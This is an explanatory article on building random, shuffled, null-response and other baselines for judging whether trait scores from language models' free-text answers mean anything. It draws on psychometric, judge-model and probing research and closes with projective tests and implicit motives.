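# Random, shuffled and null-response baselines for scoring psychological traits in language model text

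## Why a trait score from free text needs a comparison

Researchers now give large language models the kinds of psychological tests that people take, on personality, values, morality and emotion, and report the results as facts about the model. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) reviewed this work as a field of its own in *Large language model psychometrics*. Many of the tests are rating scales. Others ask an open question and let the model answer in its own words, which is closer to ordinary use but much harder to score, because a person or a program has to turn a paragraph into a number.

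A trait score should measure a construct, meaning a psychological property such as anxiety or agreeableness. For models, Ye and colleagues use "construct" to mean only a systematic pattern in the responses, with no claim about an inner state behind it. Supporting even this weaker claim requires comparing the score with a baseline, which is the score that the same procedure gives when the property is absent or when researchers have removed its link to the text.

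### One score from question to claim

In *LMLPA*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024) rewrote the Big Five Inventory, a standard questionnaire for five broad personality traits, as 44 open questions for language models. One question is how far the model's responses on artistic and creative topics lack range or depth. OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo replied that it often showed a limited range, because it felt more comfortable "sticking to what I know and have experience with". Raters placed the reply on a five-point scale from "Very Conservative" to "Very Open". *LMLPA* concludes from such scores that language models have distinct personality traits and that its system can quantify them.

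Researchers usually turn a reply into a number with a rubric, which defines in writing what each score means. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) give one in full in *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations*. They had models play 75 fictional characters and public figures, along with personas drawn from anonymous chat logs, and gave each 18 open prompts, three for each of six narrow traits. For one assertiveness prompt, a 1 means that the persona almost never states a view and follows others throughout. A 3 means that it states a view and then leaves the matter to others, and a 5 means that it pushes others towards its preference and holds firm under disagreement. Another language model scores each answer in three separate calls, and the item's score is the mean.

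That second model is instructed to ignore length and vivid writing, and to look for evidence against a high score before giving one. These instructions are sensible, but they don't establish that the model follows them. The assertiveness rubric also has no level for an answer with no bearing on assertiveness, yet the procedure still gives such an answer a score. Even the lowest level describes someone who gives way, which is a finding about character.

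### What does the scoring

A scorer is anything that turns a text into a number, and the simplest kind counts words. Psychologists built one such program, Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count, to count words by psychological category in human writing, and researchers have since run it on model output. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) counted disclaimers, offers of further help and refusal phrases in 2,500 free-text samples, then compared the counts with people's ratings of the same text. Models whose answers contained more refusal phrases tended to get lower human ratings for guardedness (a correlation of −0.42, on a scale from −1 to 1). The counting was presumably reliable enough, but the refusal count did not measure guardedness.

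Trained classifiers assign labels instead. Zheng and colleagues used BART-Large-MNLI, a model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They gave it the reply as the premise and a set of candidate conclusions, such as "The personality of the respondent is Very Open", and it estimated how likely each conclusion was to follow.

Using human raters is slow and expensive. Contreras paid 151 people to rate a subset of 300 samples. They produced 906 ratings, each covering five statements about the model's behaviour.

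Most recent work uses a language model as the scorer, or judge. In *Large Language Model Agent Personality and Response Appropriateness* (2025), Google's Gemini labelled each reply from a poetry-specialist agent as introvert or extrovert. The researchers chose a judge from a different company than the agent's model to avoid a model favouring its own output. But a reply about the metre of a sonnet may show neither disposition, and the judge would still have to choose one of the two labels.

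Researchers often defend their scorers by showing that the scorers agree with one another. Zheng and colleagues gave the same 44 replies to three human raters, the classifier and a GPT-4-Turbo judge. Correlations with the individual humans' scores were high, at 0.83 to 0.88 for the judge and 0.70 to 0.81 for the classifier. Part of the agreement may come from the design, since the prompt told the model writing the replies to use a word such as "always", "rarely" or "never" in each one, and a rater could score many replies fairly well from that word alone (the study asked for a reason in every reply partly to prevent this). The more important limitation is that all the raters saw replies to questions about the trait, so we can't tell from their agreement how any of them would have scored text in which the trait was missing.

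### When a score is evidence

A score supports a property only as far as that score is more probable if the property is present than if it is absent. Statisticians write the comparison as a ratio:

P(score | property present) ÷ P(score | property absent)

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the score if the writer has the trait, divided by its probability if the writer does not. Multiplying the prior odds of the trait by this ratio gives the odds after seeing the score, so a ratio of 1 means the score is no evidence at all. Knowing that an anxious writer would probably score about this high gives only the numerator, which is not enough to tell whether the score is evidence of anxiety.

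A text can score above a baseline and still provide very slight evidence against the trait. In an invented example, a judge model gives a chatbot's answer an anxiety score of 6 out of 10, which on its own suggests moderate anxiety. Using the same rubric, the judge gives an average of 5.5 to texts such as instructions for descaling a kettle, and an average of 7 to texts by plainly anxious writers. If both sets of scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.5, a score of 6 is about 0.85 times as likely for a text by an anxious writer as for a text like the kettle instructions. Someone who began at even odds should now put the probability of anxiety at 46%, because 6 is closer to the baseline average than to the anxious writers' average.

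If the irrelevant texts instead average 1 and everything else stays the same, the ratio rises to about 200, and even odds become a probability above 99%. The exact figure depends on the bell curves, which are a crude assumption near the end of a ten-point scale, but the direction of the change does not. The chatbot's answer, the rubric and the score of 6 are the same in both cases. Averaging more answers would not help in the first case, because a larger sample reduces the scatter but leaves the 5.5 unchanged.

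Something close to the first case has happened in practice, though not with a psychological trait. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025) scored models' attempts to decrypt text, partly with a similarity measure based on the number of single-character edits between the attempt and the right answer. Some plainly wrong attempts scored above zero, so the researchers also scored "Lorem Ipsum", the mock Latin that printers use as filler. It got 0.18 to 0.19 on every cipher, including ciphers that no model could be expected to break, and the researchers now treat 0.18 as the floor. Two other measures in the study, one of exact matches and one of shared word sequences, scored the filler at practically zero. The floor therefore comes from the similarity measure, and nobody could have found it from the models' attempts alone.

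The property can be made absent by using filler text, empty answers, scrambled answers or answers paired with the wrong question, and each removes something different. Psychologists faced the same difficulty long before language models with projective tests, which infer personality from people's free responses to ambiguous material. Even a large ratio against irrelevant text does not establish construct validity. *Natural Language Processing Psychometrics* (2026) warns that a model may predict a score without measuring the intended construct.

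### Three claims that need different comparisons

"The model is anxious" can mean several things, and a comparison that supports one of them may be useless for another.

The score may mean that the model has a high level of the trait. This is the claim in the kettle example, and supporting it requires scores for text without the trait, from the same scorer using the same rubric.

A high score may mean that the model has more of the trait than another model. The score given to irrelevant text matters less for this comparison, provided that it is the same for both models. If irrelevant text scores 5.5 and the two models score 7 and 6, they still differ by one point. But the comparison can mislead if the models differ in something else that affects the score. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) demonstrates this for rating-scale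 questionnaires, which usually include forward items ("I am talkative") and reverse items ("I am quiet"). Suppose that a respondent's average on the forward items is the trait plus a general tendency to pick high numbers, and the average on the reverse items is that tendency minus the trait. If trait and tendency are unrelated, the covariance of the two averages across respondents equals the variance of the tendency minus the variance of the trait. A negative correlation therefore means that respondents differ mainly in the trait, and a positive one means that they differ mainly in how they use the scale. The correlation was −0.82 for humans and +0.68 for language models, so most of the apparent personality differences between models were differences in response habits.

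Length, politeness or formatting could bias trait scores from free text, much as a tendency to agree biases questionnaire scores. The choice of scorer can also change how models rank. Contreras averaged the ratings for each of 25 models and found that the human averages correlated at 0.51 with those from a panel of three judge models. For deference the correlation was 0.25, too low to distinguish from zero with so few models, so a claim that one model is more deferential than another would depend heavily on who did the rating.

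The remaining claim is that the profile is consistent and the model's own. Zhang and colleagues tested consistency by correlating each persona's questionnaire answers with its scores in two behavioural tests (the open prompts and a set of multiple-choice scenarios). For the 75 well-known personas, the average correlation ran from 0.74 to 0.92, depending on how much information the model had been given about the persona. But the correlations would also be high if nearly every persona came out respectful, curious and even-tempered, because nearly any persona's questionnaire would then fit nearly any other persona's test answers.

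So the useful comparison is with other personas' questionnaires, and the study made it. Given one persona's open-ended scores, how often is its own questionnaire the best match among the 75? About 10% of the time, against 1.3% by chance. The true match also ranked, on average, in the top fifth. There is something individual in the profiles, well beyond luck, and in nine cases out of ten some other persona's questionnaire fitted better. Neither fact is visible in a correlation of 0.9. (These were characters that the models played. For a claim about a model's own profile, the comparison would be with other models.)

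### Two uses of shuffling

Papers in this area use "shuffling" for two operations with opposite purposes.

One method randomises the order of questions or answer options so that order effects average out. Zhang and colleagues gave each persona its questionnaire five times, reordering the items each time, and took the median. Order effects can be large. In *Changing Answer Order Can Decrease MMLU Accuracy*, Gupta, Pantoja and colleagues (2024) reordered the answer options in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, without changing anything else about the questions. They gave credit only for questions that a model answered correctly both before and after. All ten models scored lower, which the scoring rule nearly guarantees, because a model cannot get more questions right both times than it got right the first time. The size of the drop is more informative. One version of Llama 3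 fell from 80.3% to 75.3%, while Gemma 7B fell from 51.7% to 38.0%.

The other operation deliberately breaks the link between texts and their labels to make a baseline. The 1.3% in the persona test is the result expected from a procedure that ignores the text. To see how far luck alone could stray from it, Zhang and colleagues randomly reassigned the persona labels 10,000 times and counted the matches each time. Random labels gave about 20 correct matches in 1,500 trials, compared with about 154 for the real labels.

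Reordering the items should hardly change a sound score, but shuffling the labels so that they no longer match the answers should make it collapse. A paper that reports "shuffled" prompts or options may have only reordered them, which reduces a source of noise but doesn't provide a baseline.

### Human norms are a reference group

Test-makers usually interpret a raw score by comparing it with the scores of a norm group, a sample of people who took the same test. Studies of language models have done the same. In *Who is ChatGPT?*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2023) compared five models' scores on thirteen scales with published human results, including those of 470 American psychology undergraduates for narcissism and related traits, and 151 workers in Canada for a sex-role inventory. The researchers acknowledge in a footnote that these are specific populations and do not represent people in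 general.

Even with a better sample, a norm would not be a baseline. The people in a norm group have the trait in ordinary amounts, so their average cannot show what the procedure returns when the trait is absent. Suppose that people's answers in the invented case average 4 for anxiety. The chatbot's 6 is then well above the human average, but the instructions for descaling a kettle also score well above it. Norms are still useful as a reference group. *When AI Takes the Couch* (2025), which put models through therapy-style questions and human inventories, reasonably argues that the scores place model outputs on a familiar scale and allow comparison across conditions, even where the human meaning of the trait does not carry over.

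Human data can serve as a baseline when the claim is about a human. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether models could predict a person's questionnaire scores from that person's writing. It compared their predictions with three alternatives: scores drawn at random from a human population, as someone who had read nothing might guess; the same model's predictions without the writing; and the midpoint of the scale. The random draw is a fair baseline because the person being scored belongs to the population. A chatbot doesn't belong to it, so the same distribution is only a reference group for a claim about a chatbot's anxiety.

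## How random, shuffled and null-response baselines are built

Researchers have no chatbots without loneliness or anxiety to sample, so they have to build the comparison themselves. They start with the ordinary procedure, in which a scorer uses a rubric to rate an answer to a question, and then replace, scramble or disconnect one part of it.

In an invented example, a researcher wants to know whether a chatbot is lonely and tells it, "Describe what happens for you when a conversation ends." It replies, "It goes quiet. Nobody is there until the next person writes, and I have no one to tell about the last one. I do not mind the quiet, but I notice it." A judge model gives this 32-word answer a 7 on a loneliness rubric that runs from 1 to 10. The baseline scores for this answer are also invented and only illustrate what a given pattern would mean.

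Few published studies seem to run such baselines on trait scores from a chatbot's free text. The better-documented examples come from educational testing, research on judge models, and interpretability research, which studies how models work internally.

### Replacing the answer

A null-response baseline keeps the question, judge and rubric but replaces the answer with one that contains nothing relevant. The usual choices are an empty text, a refusal, and one fixed sentence for every question. Each should go through the same prompt as often as the real answers. Calls in which the judge returns no number should be recorded separately, because software that fills such gaps with a default value would otherwise determine the baseline.

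Suppose the judge gives the empty text a 1, the sentence "Thank you, that is an interesting question to consider" a 2, and the refusal "I would rather not talk about that" a 5. The refusal is not really neutral, since a reader might well see withdrawal in it, and averaging all three scores into a baseline of 2.7 would hide this.

Pooling different nulls has misled researchers. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) gave judge models pairs of identical texts, for which the only sensible verdict is a tie. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, declared a tie in all 40 calls with ordinary text but picked a winner in all 80 calls where the texts were empty or contained only spaces. The pooled false-preference rate is 67%, even though every error came from blank texts. The 80 calls also repeated just two prompts, so they show little beyond how the judge handles those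 two odd inputs. A fixed sentence is usually a more informative null than an empty text, which tests how the software handles an edge case as well as how the scorer behaves.

Unlike most null responses, random text can be made as long as the real answer. It consists of words, sentences or whole passages drawn from a source unrelated to the trait until they match the real answer's word count. Ideally, the source is the same chatbot's writing on other subjects, so that vocabulary and polish stay similar. The draw should be repeated many times for each answer, because a single draw may be unusual and the comparison requires the spread of the baseline scores as well as their average.

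For the loneliness answer, the researcher might draw 32 words from the chatbot's advice on repotting a fern. If passages like this average 2, the judge doesn't give a 7 to just any short, fluent passage. But the answer's subject could still explain its score. A passage of the same length about a dark, empty railway station after the last train might get a 6, even though it describes nobody's feelings. Researchers can check for both effects by drawing one set of passages at random from all the texts and another from texts on a similar subject.

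### Scrambling the answer

To scramble words, we put the answer's words in random order, leave the question and rubric unchanged, and repeat with many orders. The judge sees something like "quiet the until nobody I mind next one notice". The chatbot wrote that it did *not* mind the quiet, but the scrambled text no longer shows what "not" applies to. If the judge still gives a 6, little of the original 7 depended on what the answer asserted.

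If a scorer only counts words, the baseline from scrambled text equals the real score. The researcher learns only that the scorer ignores grammar, which was already clear from its design.

Scrambling sentences keeps each one whole and changes only their order, so the baseline shows whether the score depends on how the answer develops. A three-sentence answer has only five new orders, and the judge would probably give all of them about a 7. That wouldn't be a problem, because loneliness need not depend on the order in which someone mentions things.

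The best-known scrambling control comes from research on theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe. Psychologists test this ability in children with stories about false beliefs. Kosinski (2023), in *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, gave such stories to language models. In one, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and cannot see inside. The model had to complete three sentences, one about the bag's contents and two that depend on Sam's belief, so the correct answers were popcorn, chocolate and chocolate. GPT-3.5, which OpenAI published in November 2022, got all three right.

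GPT-3.5 might have been responding only to how often each word occurred. Kosinski had already used "popcorn" and "chocolate" equally often. He then scrambled the story's words 10,000 times, leaving the three sentences intact. GPT-3.5 produced the right pattern for 3% of the scrambled stories. A scrambled story could equally have come from a version with the two words swapped, so the 3% averages the rates for both possible patterns. For another story, about a cat moved from a basket to a box, the rate was 11%. Tossing a coin for each sentence would give 12.5%.

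The results support Kosinski's conclusion that word frequencies alone did not drive the answers. But the 12.5% chance rate is of limited use as a comparison, because GPT-3.5 did not answer at random. Its most common response to the scrambled popcorn story was "popcorn" three times, in 48% of cases. For the cat story it was "basket" three times, in 67% of cases. A model that repeats one word can't produce a pattern in which the answer changes, so a rate below chance may only reflect a tendency to fall back on repetition.

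Scrambling also removed more than the argument required, because it took out the phrase about the label along with the facts from which a reader works out Sam's belief. A model that merely copied the word on the label would therefore have passed the intact story and failed the scrambled one. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) recounts a later test that changed a single fact, making the bag transparent so that Sam can see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 failed to recognise that her belief was now different.

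These results are out of date as findings about models. In Kosinski's 2023 paper, GPT-4 solved 95% of the tasks. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) reports that it solved 75% in his 2024 study, comparable to six-year-old children. Newer models have since replaced both systems. But an edit that removes only the property in question is still a more precise control than a scramble that removes nearly everything. For the loneliness answer, that would mean writing "A friend is there until the next person writes, and I have someone to tell about the last one", and leaving the rest unchanged.

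### Pairing the answer with the wrong question

A mismatched-pair baseline keeps the text of every question and answer unchanged but pairs each question with the answer to a different question. Each answer is used once, and the new pairs are checked to make sure that no answer is still with its own question.

Walsh and Ivan (2026) give the fullest worked example in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*. They studied an automated system that scores students' short answers from 1 to 5 for skills such as collaboration. Both work for the company that administers the test. OpenAI's GPT-5 models pick out features of each answer, and a regression turns the features into a score. Walsh and Ivan shuffled 545 answers among 30 questions. A plain random shuffle would have left about one answer in thirty with its own question, so it is important to check for these matches.

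The answers averaged 3.11 when paired with the right questions, 2.38 with a different question about the same skill, and 1.69 with a question about a different skill. The two drops are about equal (0.73 and 0.69 points), so the system apparently penalised answers both for missing the question and for showing the wrong skill. The lowest average is still well above the minimum score of 1, which only 35% of the answers paired with a question about a different skill received.

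The same method is harder to interpret for a trait. The judge might still give the loneliness answer a 7 when it is paired with "How would you plan a week of meals for a family?" That would be a serious fault in a skills test, but a reply about silence and absent company is arguably just as lonely when it is off the subject. If the score fell to 2, the judge might only be marking it down for being irrelevant.

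For traits, mismatching the text's owner is often more useful than mismatching the question. Zhang and colleagues did this when they compared each character's open-ended scores with the other characters' questionnaires. Here, the same test would check whether the chatbot's loneliness scores match its own behaviour on a separate measure of loneliness better than they match other chatbots' behaviour on that measure.

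### Shuffling the labels

Shuffling labels requires a set of answers, because a single answer has no other to swap labels with. Suppose a researcher collects 40 answers from chatbots playing lonely characters and 40 from chatbots playing sociable ones, and the lonely characters score 2.5 points higher on average. To build the baseline, the researcher randomly reassigns the 80 labels, recomputes the difference, and repeats this thousands of times. Each answer keeps its text and score but is equally likely to be labelled lonely or sociable. The differences will centre on zero, and a permutation test uses their spread as the range that chance could produce.

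A different kind of random label comes from interpretability research. Researchers there train probes, small classifiers that predict a property of a word, such as its part of speech, from the numbers a language model computes for it internally. A probe that predicts well may have found the property in the model, or it may have learned the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to tell these apart. They gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 part-of-speech tags at random, in roughly the real proportions, and kept that tag wherever the word occurred. The tags are arbitrary, so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

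Hewitt and Liang tested two probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018. A linear probe got 97.2% of the real tags and 71.2% of the random tags right, while a probe with an extra layer got 97.3% and 92.8%. They call the difference between these two accuracies selectivity. It was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the larger one, a gap that could not be seen from accuracy on the real tags alone.

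The design requires each word to keep the same tag wherever it appears. If every occurrence had its own random tag, the probes would have no rule to learn. They would all score at chance on new text, and the control could not measure memorising.

A classifier trained to detect loneliness can memorise in a similar way. Suppose the 80 answers come from eight characters, ten from each. The classifier might learn that the character who keeps mentioning nets and tides is lonely, without learning anything about loneliness. Randomly assigning one label to all of a character's answers would reveal this, whereas randomly labelling each answer separately would not. If the classifier still predicts the characters' random labels well for new answers from the same characters, it must be recognising the characters.

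*Probing via Prompting* (2022) exposed a problem with control tasks. It tested a probe that works by prompting the model, and the probe predicted random tags with 74.48% accuracy, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real ones. That gap made it the least selective probe in the study, but the study's other tests indicated the opposite. *Probing via Prompting* attributed the contradiction to the assumption that accuracy on random labels depends only on the probe. If the model's internal representations make words easy to identify, memorising is easier for any probe. Hewitt and Liang had already seen signs of this. Their linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first, but 5.4 points more selective, and they suggested that word identity was less accessible in the second layer.

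*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaced probe accuracy with a measure of how compactly the labels can be transmitted using the model's internal representations. It argued that this removes the need to tune each probe against a control.

Despite this, control tasks are still used. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, presents them as a baseline for probes. *Refit the Probe* (2026) swapped whole sequences of labels between cases, which preserves any pattern that runs along a sequence. On a bracket-matching task, the control probes averaged between 24.15% and 24.32%, close to the 24.23% achieved by knowing only the position in the sequence. The probes with the real labels reached 100%.

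### Leaving the answer unread

A random scorer produces a number without using the text. The simplest version draws a whole number from 1 to 10, each with equal probability, so its scores average 5.5 in the long run.

Real judges do not spread their scores so evenly. *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (2026) reports that judge models favour particular numbers whatever the text, and estimates this bias by asking a judge for random numbers. A fairer random scorer therefore draws each answer's score from the pool of all the scores the judge gave to the real answers. If the judge gives 40% of answers a 7, this scorer will match the 7 for the loneliness answer 40% of the time. If two judges share that bias, one will match the other's 7 by chance 40% of the time, so a study that offers such matches as evidence should compare their rate with 40%, not one in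 ten.

An even cruder scorer gives every text the same number. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses it to show that a scorer can be reliable without measuring anything. This scorer passes every test of consistency because its scores never change when someone edits the length, format or wording of an answer.

### Changing the question

Researchers can also leave the scorer alone and change what the chatbot responds to.

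The Thematic Apperception Test, a projective test from the 1930s, includes a baseline of this sort. The subject tells a story about each of a series of pictures of ambiguous social situations. One of the 31 cards in the full set is blank, so the subject has to invent everything. In *Projective Psychological Assessment of Large Multimodal Models Using Thematic Apperception Tests*, Dzega, Elyashar and colleagues (2026) gave the test to 15 models that accept images, but used only seven cards and left out the blank one. Judge models scored the stories on eight scales, and the researchers concluded that all the models consistently fail to perceive and regulate aggression. Stories for the blank card would have helped to show how far the pictures influenced those scores. But the instruction would still have sounded like a test, so these stories would not have settled whether the models had recognised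 a psychological test and answered cautiously, a possibility that Dzega and colleagues raise.

A blank stimulus built from a written question keeps the instruction and the requested length but leaves out the situation. For example, the chatbot might get only "Describe anything you like, in about 30 words." It might then write about a lighthouse keeper, and the judge might give that text a 6.

A high score on most baselines, such as a null response or random text, weakens the claim that the chatbot is lonely. With a blank stimulus, a high score instead removes one objection to the claim, that the question about conversations ending introduced the loneliness. The score could still be high because very short fiction tends to be about solitary people, whoever writes it.

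A neutral-prompt control keeps a real question but removes the invitation to show the trait. The researcher writes a prompt of the same form and length, gives it to the same chatbot, and scores the reply with the same rubric. "Describe what happens on screen when a conversation ends" has nine words, like the original, and differs from it only in "on screen". If the chatbot replies that the text box clears and the judge gives that reply a 2, the judge does not give the chatbot's everyday prose a 7. This doesn't show whether the 7 describes the chatbot, because almost any writer might sound lonelier when asked what an ending is like for them. Experiments on framing are needed to separate the chatbot's trait from the effect of the question.

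### What each baseline can exclude

The rival explanations in the table are reasons the chatbot might have scored 7 without being lonely. In the rows for scrambled text, a baseline rules out the rival explanation only if the scrambled text scores clearly lower than the real text.

| Baseline | Keeps fixed | Destroys | Rival it can exclude | Rival it cannot exclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Null response | Question, scorer, rubric | All relevant content, and usually the length | The scorer gives about this score to anything | Fluent text on any subject gets this score |
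| Random text of the same length | Scorer, rubric, length; grammar too, if the draw uses whole sentences | Subject, and any link to the question | Any text of this length gets this score | The subject alone brings the score |
| Scrambled words | Vocabulary, length, question | Grammar, negation, every assertion | The vocabulary alone brings the score | Stock phrases bring it, or the scorer is marking down unreadable text |
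| Scrambled sentences | Every sentence, subject, length | The order in which the answer develops | Separate sentences are enough to bring the score | The scorer rewards a tidy structure |
| Mismatched pairs | Every question and every answer | The match between them | The answer would fit any question, or any persona, equally well | The scorer punishes irrelevance and ignores the trait |
| Shuffled labels | All texts and scores, and the number of cases with each label | The link between score and label | Luck in a small sample | Something else differs along with the label, such as length |
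| Random scorer | The judge's habitual spread of scores | Any use of the text | Agreement comes from favourite numbers | The scorer reads tone or length and not the trait |
| Blank stimulus | Model, instruction, scorer | The content of the picture or question | The picture or question supplied the trait | The genre or the test-like instruction supplied it |
| Neutral prompt | Model, scorer, form and length of the prompt | The invitation to show the trait | The model's ordinary prose gets this score | Any writer would answer such a question this way |

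No single baseline can test all the rival explanations in the last column, because they differ too much. Fluent random text on a similar subject is usually the most useful baseline for a claim about the level of a trait. A claim about a difference between models or characters needs shuffled labels.

### Errors of construction

Random words are easy to generate but usually make a poor baseline, because the text is ungrammatical as well as irrelevant and a scorer can react to the wrong defect. In one experiment, Walsh and Ivan randomly substituted, deleted or inserted characters in answers. The average score fell from 3.11 to 2.98 with 30% of the characters altered, to 2.24 with 40%, and to 1.70 with 50%, when the answers were close to random strings. In a separate experiment, readable answers to a question about a different skill averaged 1.69. The last two averages are nearly equal, but the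 first is low because the system could not read the answers and the second because the answers showed the wrong skill.

With loneliness, this error sets the baseline too low and exaggerates the gap between it and the real answer. A judge that finds nothing readable may give the lowest score. The real answer's 7 is then compared with a 1, when ordinary prose about ferns might have scored a 4. Drawing whole sentences or passages avoids most of the problem. It also helps to have people, or a different model, rate the readability of the real and random texts without mentioning the trait.

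Length is the most common mismatch. The refusal in the loneliness example has seven words and the real answer has 32, so a judge that gives longer texts higher scores would separate them even if it didn't measure loneliness. Usami and colleagues set a usable rule for the pairs of different answers in their main study. The two answers could differ by at most 20 words and by at most 25% in relative length, and they chose the eligible pairs with the smallest remaining difference. For a 32-word answer, the 25% limit allows roughly 24 to 40 words.

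A rule that controls for length has to avoid favoring shorter answers as well as longer ones. RewardBench, a public benchmark for models that rate answers, required the correct answer in each pair to be no longer than the wrong one, so that long answers would have no advantage. Chen and colleagues found that this reversed the bias. The shorter answer was correct in 59.7% of pairs, so always picking it would do better than chance.

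Chen and colleagues also tested a predictor that used only surface features on five public sets of labels, and it recovered between 55% and 67% of the labels. The same check applies directly to trait baselines, where it tests whether length, punctuation and formatting alone can distinguish the real answers from the substitutes. If they can, the matching has failed, and a difference in trait scores may come from those features.

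Padding a short null response to the right length can change its score. When Walsh and Ivan repeated each student's answer, the average score fell from 3.11 to 2.82. Restating the scenario made the answers 77% longer and left the average at 3.12, while adding one stock sentence about being respectful and non-judgmental raised it to 3.28. Restating the question therefore looks like the safest padding, at least for that system. When the score measures a trait, though, restating the question can distort it, because a question about loneliness puts the word "lonely" into a text that should have nothing to do with loneliness.

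Another way to get matching texts is to find real answers in which people see no sign of the trait. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) did something close to this when it checked a judge that scores answers from 0 to 100 between two opposite poles of a trait. Four people read 100 answers without knowing which pole the model had been told to express, and they saw a clear pole in 79% of them. The remaining 21% are fluent, on topic and of ordinary length, and the study used such answers to estimate how often the judge wrongly detects a trait. This method requires people to read the answers, and about 20 answers give only a rough estimate.

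Shuffling can also mislead when the two groups answer different mixes of questions. In the earlier example of 40 lonely and 40 sociable characters, 30 of the lonely characters' answers might be about conversations ending and 10 about planning meals, with the numbers reversed for the sociable characters. If every answer about conversations ending scores 7 and every answer about meals scores 2, whoever gives it, the lonely characters average 5.75 and the sociable ones 3.25. This is the same 2.5-point difference as before, and it comes entirely from the questions.

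If the researcher shuffles the labels across all 80 answers, the differences centre on zero with a standard deviation of about 0.56. The real difference is more than four standard deviations from zero, which looks like firm evidence of an effect. Shuffling within each question preserves that question's uneven label counts, so every shuffle gives a difference of exactly 2.5 and the apparent effect disappears.

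Careful studies shuffle labels only within groups of comparable items. Zhang and colleagues shuffled persona labels separately within each of 20 combinations of answering model and type of persona description. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tested probes that predict whether inserting one of a model's internal states into another run will succeed. States from early in the model's written reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well from position alone. The study therefore shuffled labels only among states at the same position. It scored probes by their probability of ranking a successful state above a failed one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The real probes still outscored the shuffled controls by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another.

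Neutral prompts fail most often through differences in length or tone. Most chatbots would answer "List the steps for closing a browser tab" with a numbered list of instructions, but would answer the question about conversations ending with a few sentences in the first person. A judge might give the list a 1 because it contains no "I". A difference in tone can instead raise the score of the trait answer if the trait question is tender ("What is it like for you when everyone has gone?") and the control is brisk, because chatbots tend to match the tone of the question.

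Matching the prompts word for word, as in the "on screen" example, does not guarantee that the replies will match. The chatbot may write 32 words about endings and 120 about the text box, so the researcher has to compare the replies for length and form as well. A neutral prompt also needs as much variety in wording as the question it controls for, so that no single phrasing decides the result. Dzega and colleagues did this for their story instruction by giving each model three versions and running each version three times on each picture.

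## The case that free responses show what questionnaires miss

Questionnaires are much easier to give and score than free-text tasks, so researchers need a reason to prefer free text. The main reason is that a trait can affect how people respond to an open task without showing up in what they report about themselves. Psychologists developed this argument for people over several decades, and some researchers now apply it to language models, where they think it is stronger.

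### The projective hypothesis and three tests

Lawrence Frank set out the reasoning in 1939, and psychologists call it the projective hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, people who have to give structure and meaning to ambiguous material draw on their own needs, conflicts and habits of thought, including some they are unaware of or would rather hide. Someone who reads "Are you an anxious person?" can see what the question is about and adjust the answer. It is much harder to guess what a good answer to an inkblot would be.

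The Rorschach test, from the early 1920s, uses ten symmetrical inkblots. The person taking it says what each blot looks like and why. Many scorers have used the Comprehensive System, John Exner's attempt to standardise the test. They record whether the object's shape fits the blot, whether colour or shading influenced the answer, and whether any figures are human, moving, cooperative or hostile. An answer such as "two people lifting a basket together" would receive codes for human movement and cooperation.

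In the Thematic Apperception Test (TAT), the story about each picture has to cover what is happening, what led up to it, what the characters think and feel, and how it ends. The original test had no standard scoring system, so psychologists wrote many of their own, which makes studies hard to compare.

A sentence completion test gives people the start of a sentence to finish. *GenPT* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a set of projective tests for language models, uses openings such as "I feel that my father is always ..." and scores each ending from 0 (very positive) to 6 (severe conflict).

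### Motives that people do not report

The most developed version of the argument concerns motives. In 1989 David McClelland, Richard Koestner and Joel Weinberger proposed that two systems drive behaviour. The implicit system works through emotion and makes some activities rewarding, whether or not the person notices. The explicit system consists of the values, beliefs and goals that people attribute to themselves. People can report their explicit motives, but they don't reliably know their implicit ones. A questionnaire on achievement would therefore measure how much someone values achieving, which may differ from how much pleasure they get from mastering something difficult.

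Researchers measure implicit motives with the Picture Story Exercise, a relative of the TAT. People write stories about pictures, and coders look for imagery of achievement, affiliation or power. To develop the coding rules, researchers aroused a motive in one group, for example by presenting a task as a test of ability, and kept the kinds of imagery that were more common in that group's stories than in a comparison group's. The comparison group worked like a neutral-prompt control. It gave the rules an empirical connection to the motive that a rubric written only from a definition lacks.

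*How do self-attributed and implicit motives differ?* (2009), an online reissue of the 1989 argument as a book chapter, describes the early evidence. In 1953, McClelland and his co-workers found that a need for achievement coded from stories helped people learn in a way that a self-reported desire for achievement did not. Two years later, deCharms and colleagues found that the two measures were uncorrelated and were associated with different behaviour. They proposed calling the story-coded need "n Achievement" and the self-reported value "v Achievement".

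If the two systems are independent, story measures and questionnaires should hardly correlate, and later reviews mostly support this prediction. Spangler's 1992 meta-analysis pooled 36 correlations for achievement and found an average of 0.088. *Meta-analytic evidence of low convergence between implicit and explicit measures* (Köllner and Schultheiss, 2014) pooled 167 correlations from 6,151 people and estimated 0.130. If both scores follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.130 means that someone above the median on one measure is above it on the other about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for unrelated measures.

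The estimates were 0.139 for achievement and 0.116 for affiliation, but only 0.038 for power, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Köllner and Schultheiss had predicted this result, reasoning that people may conceal a wish for power when asked about it directly on a questionnaire.

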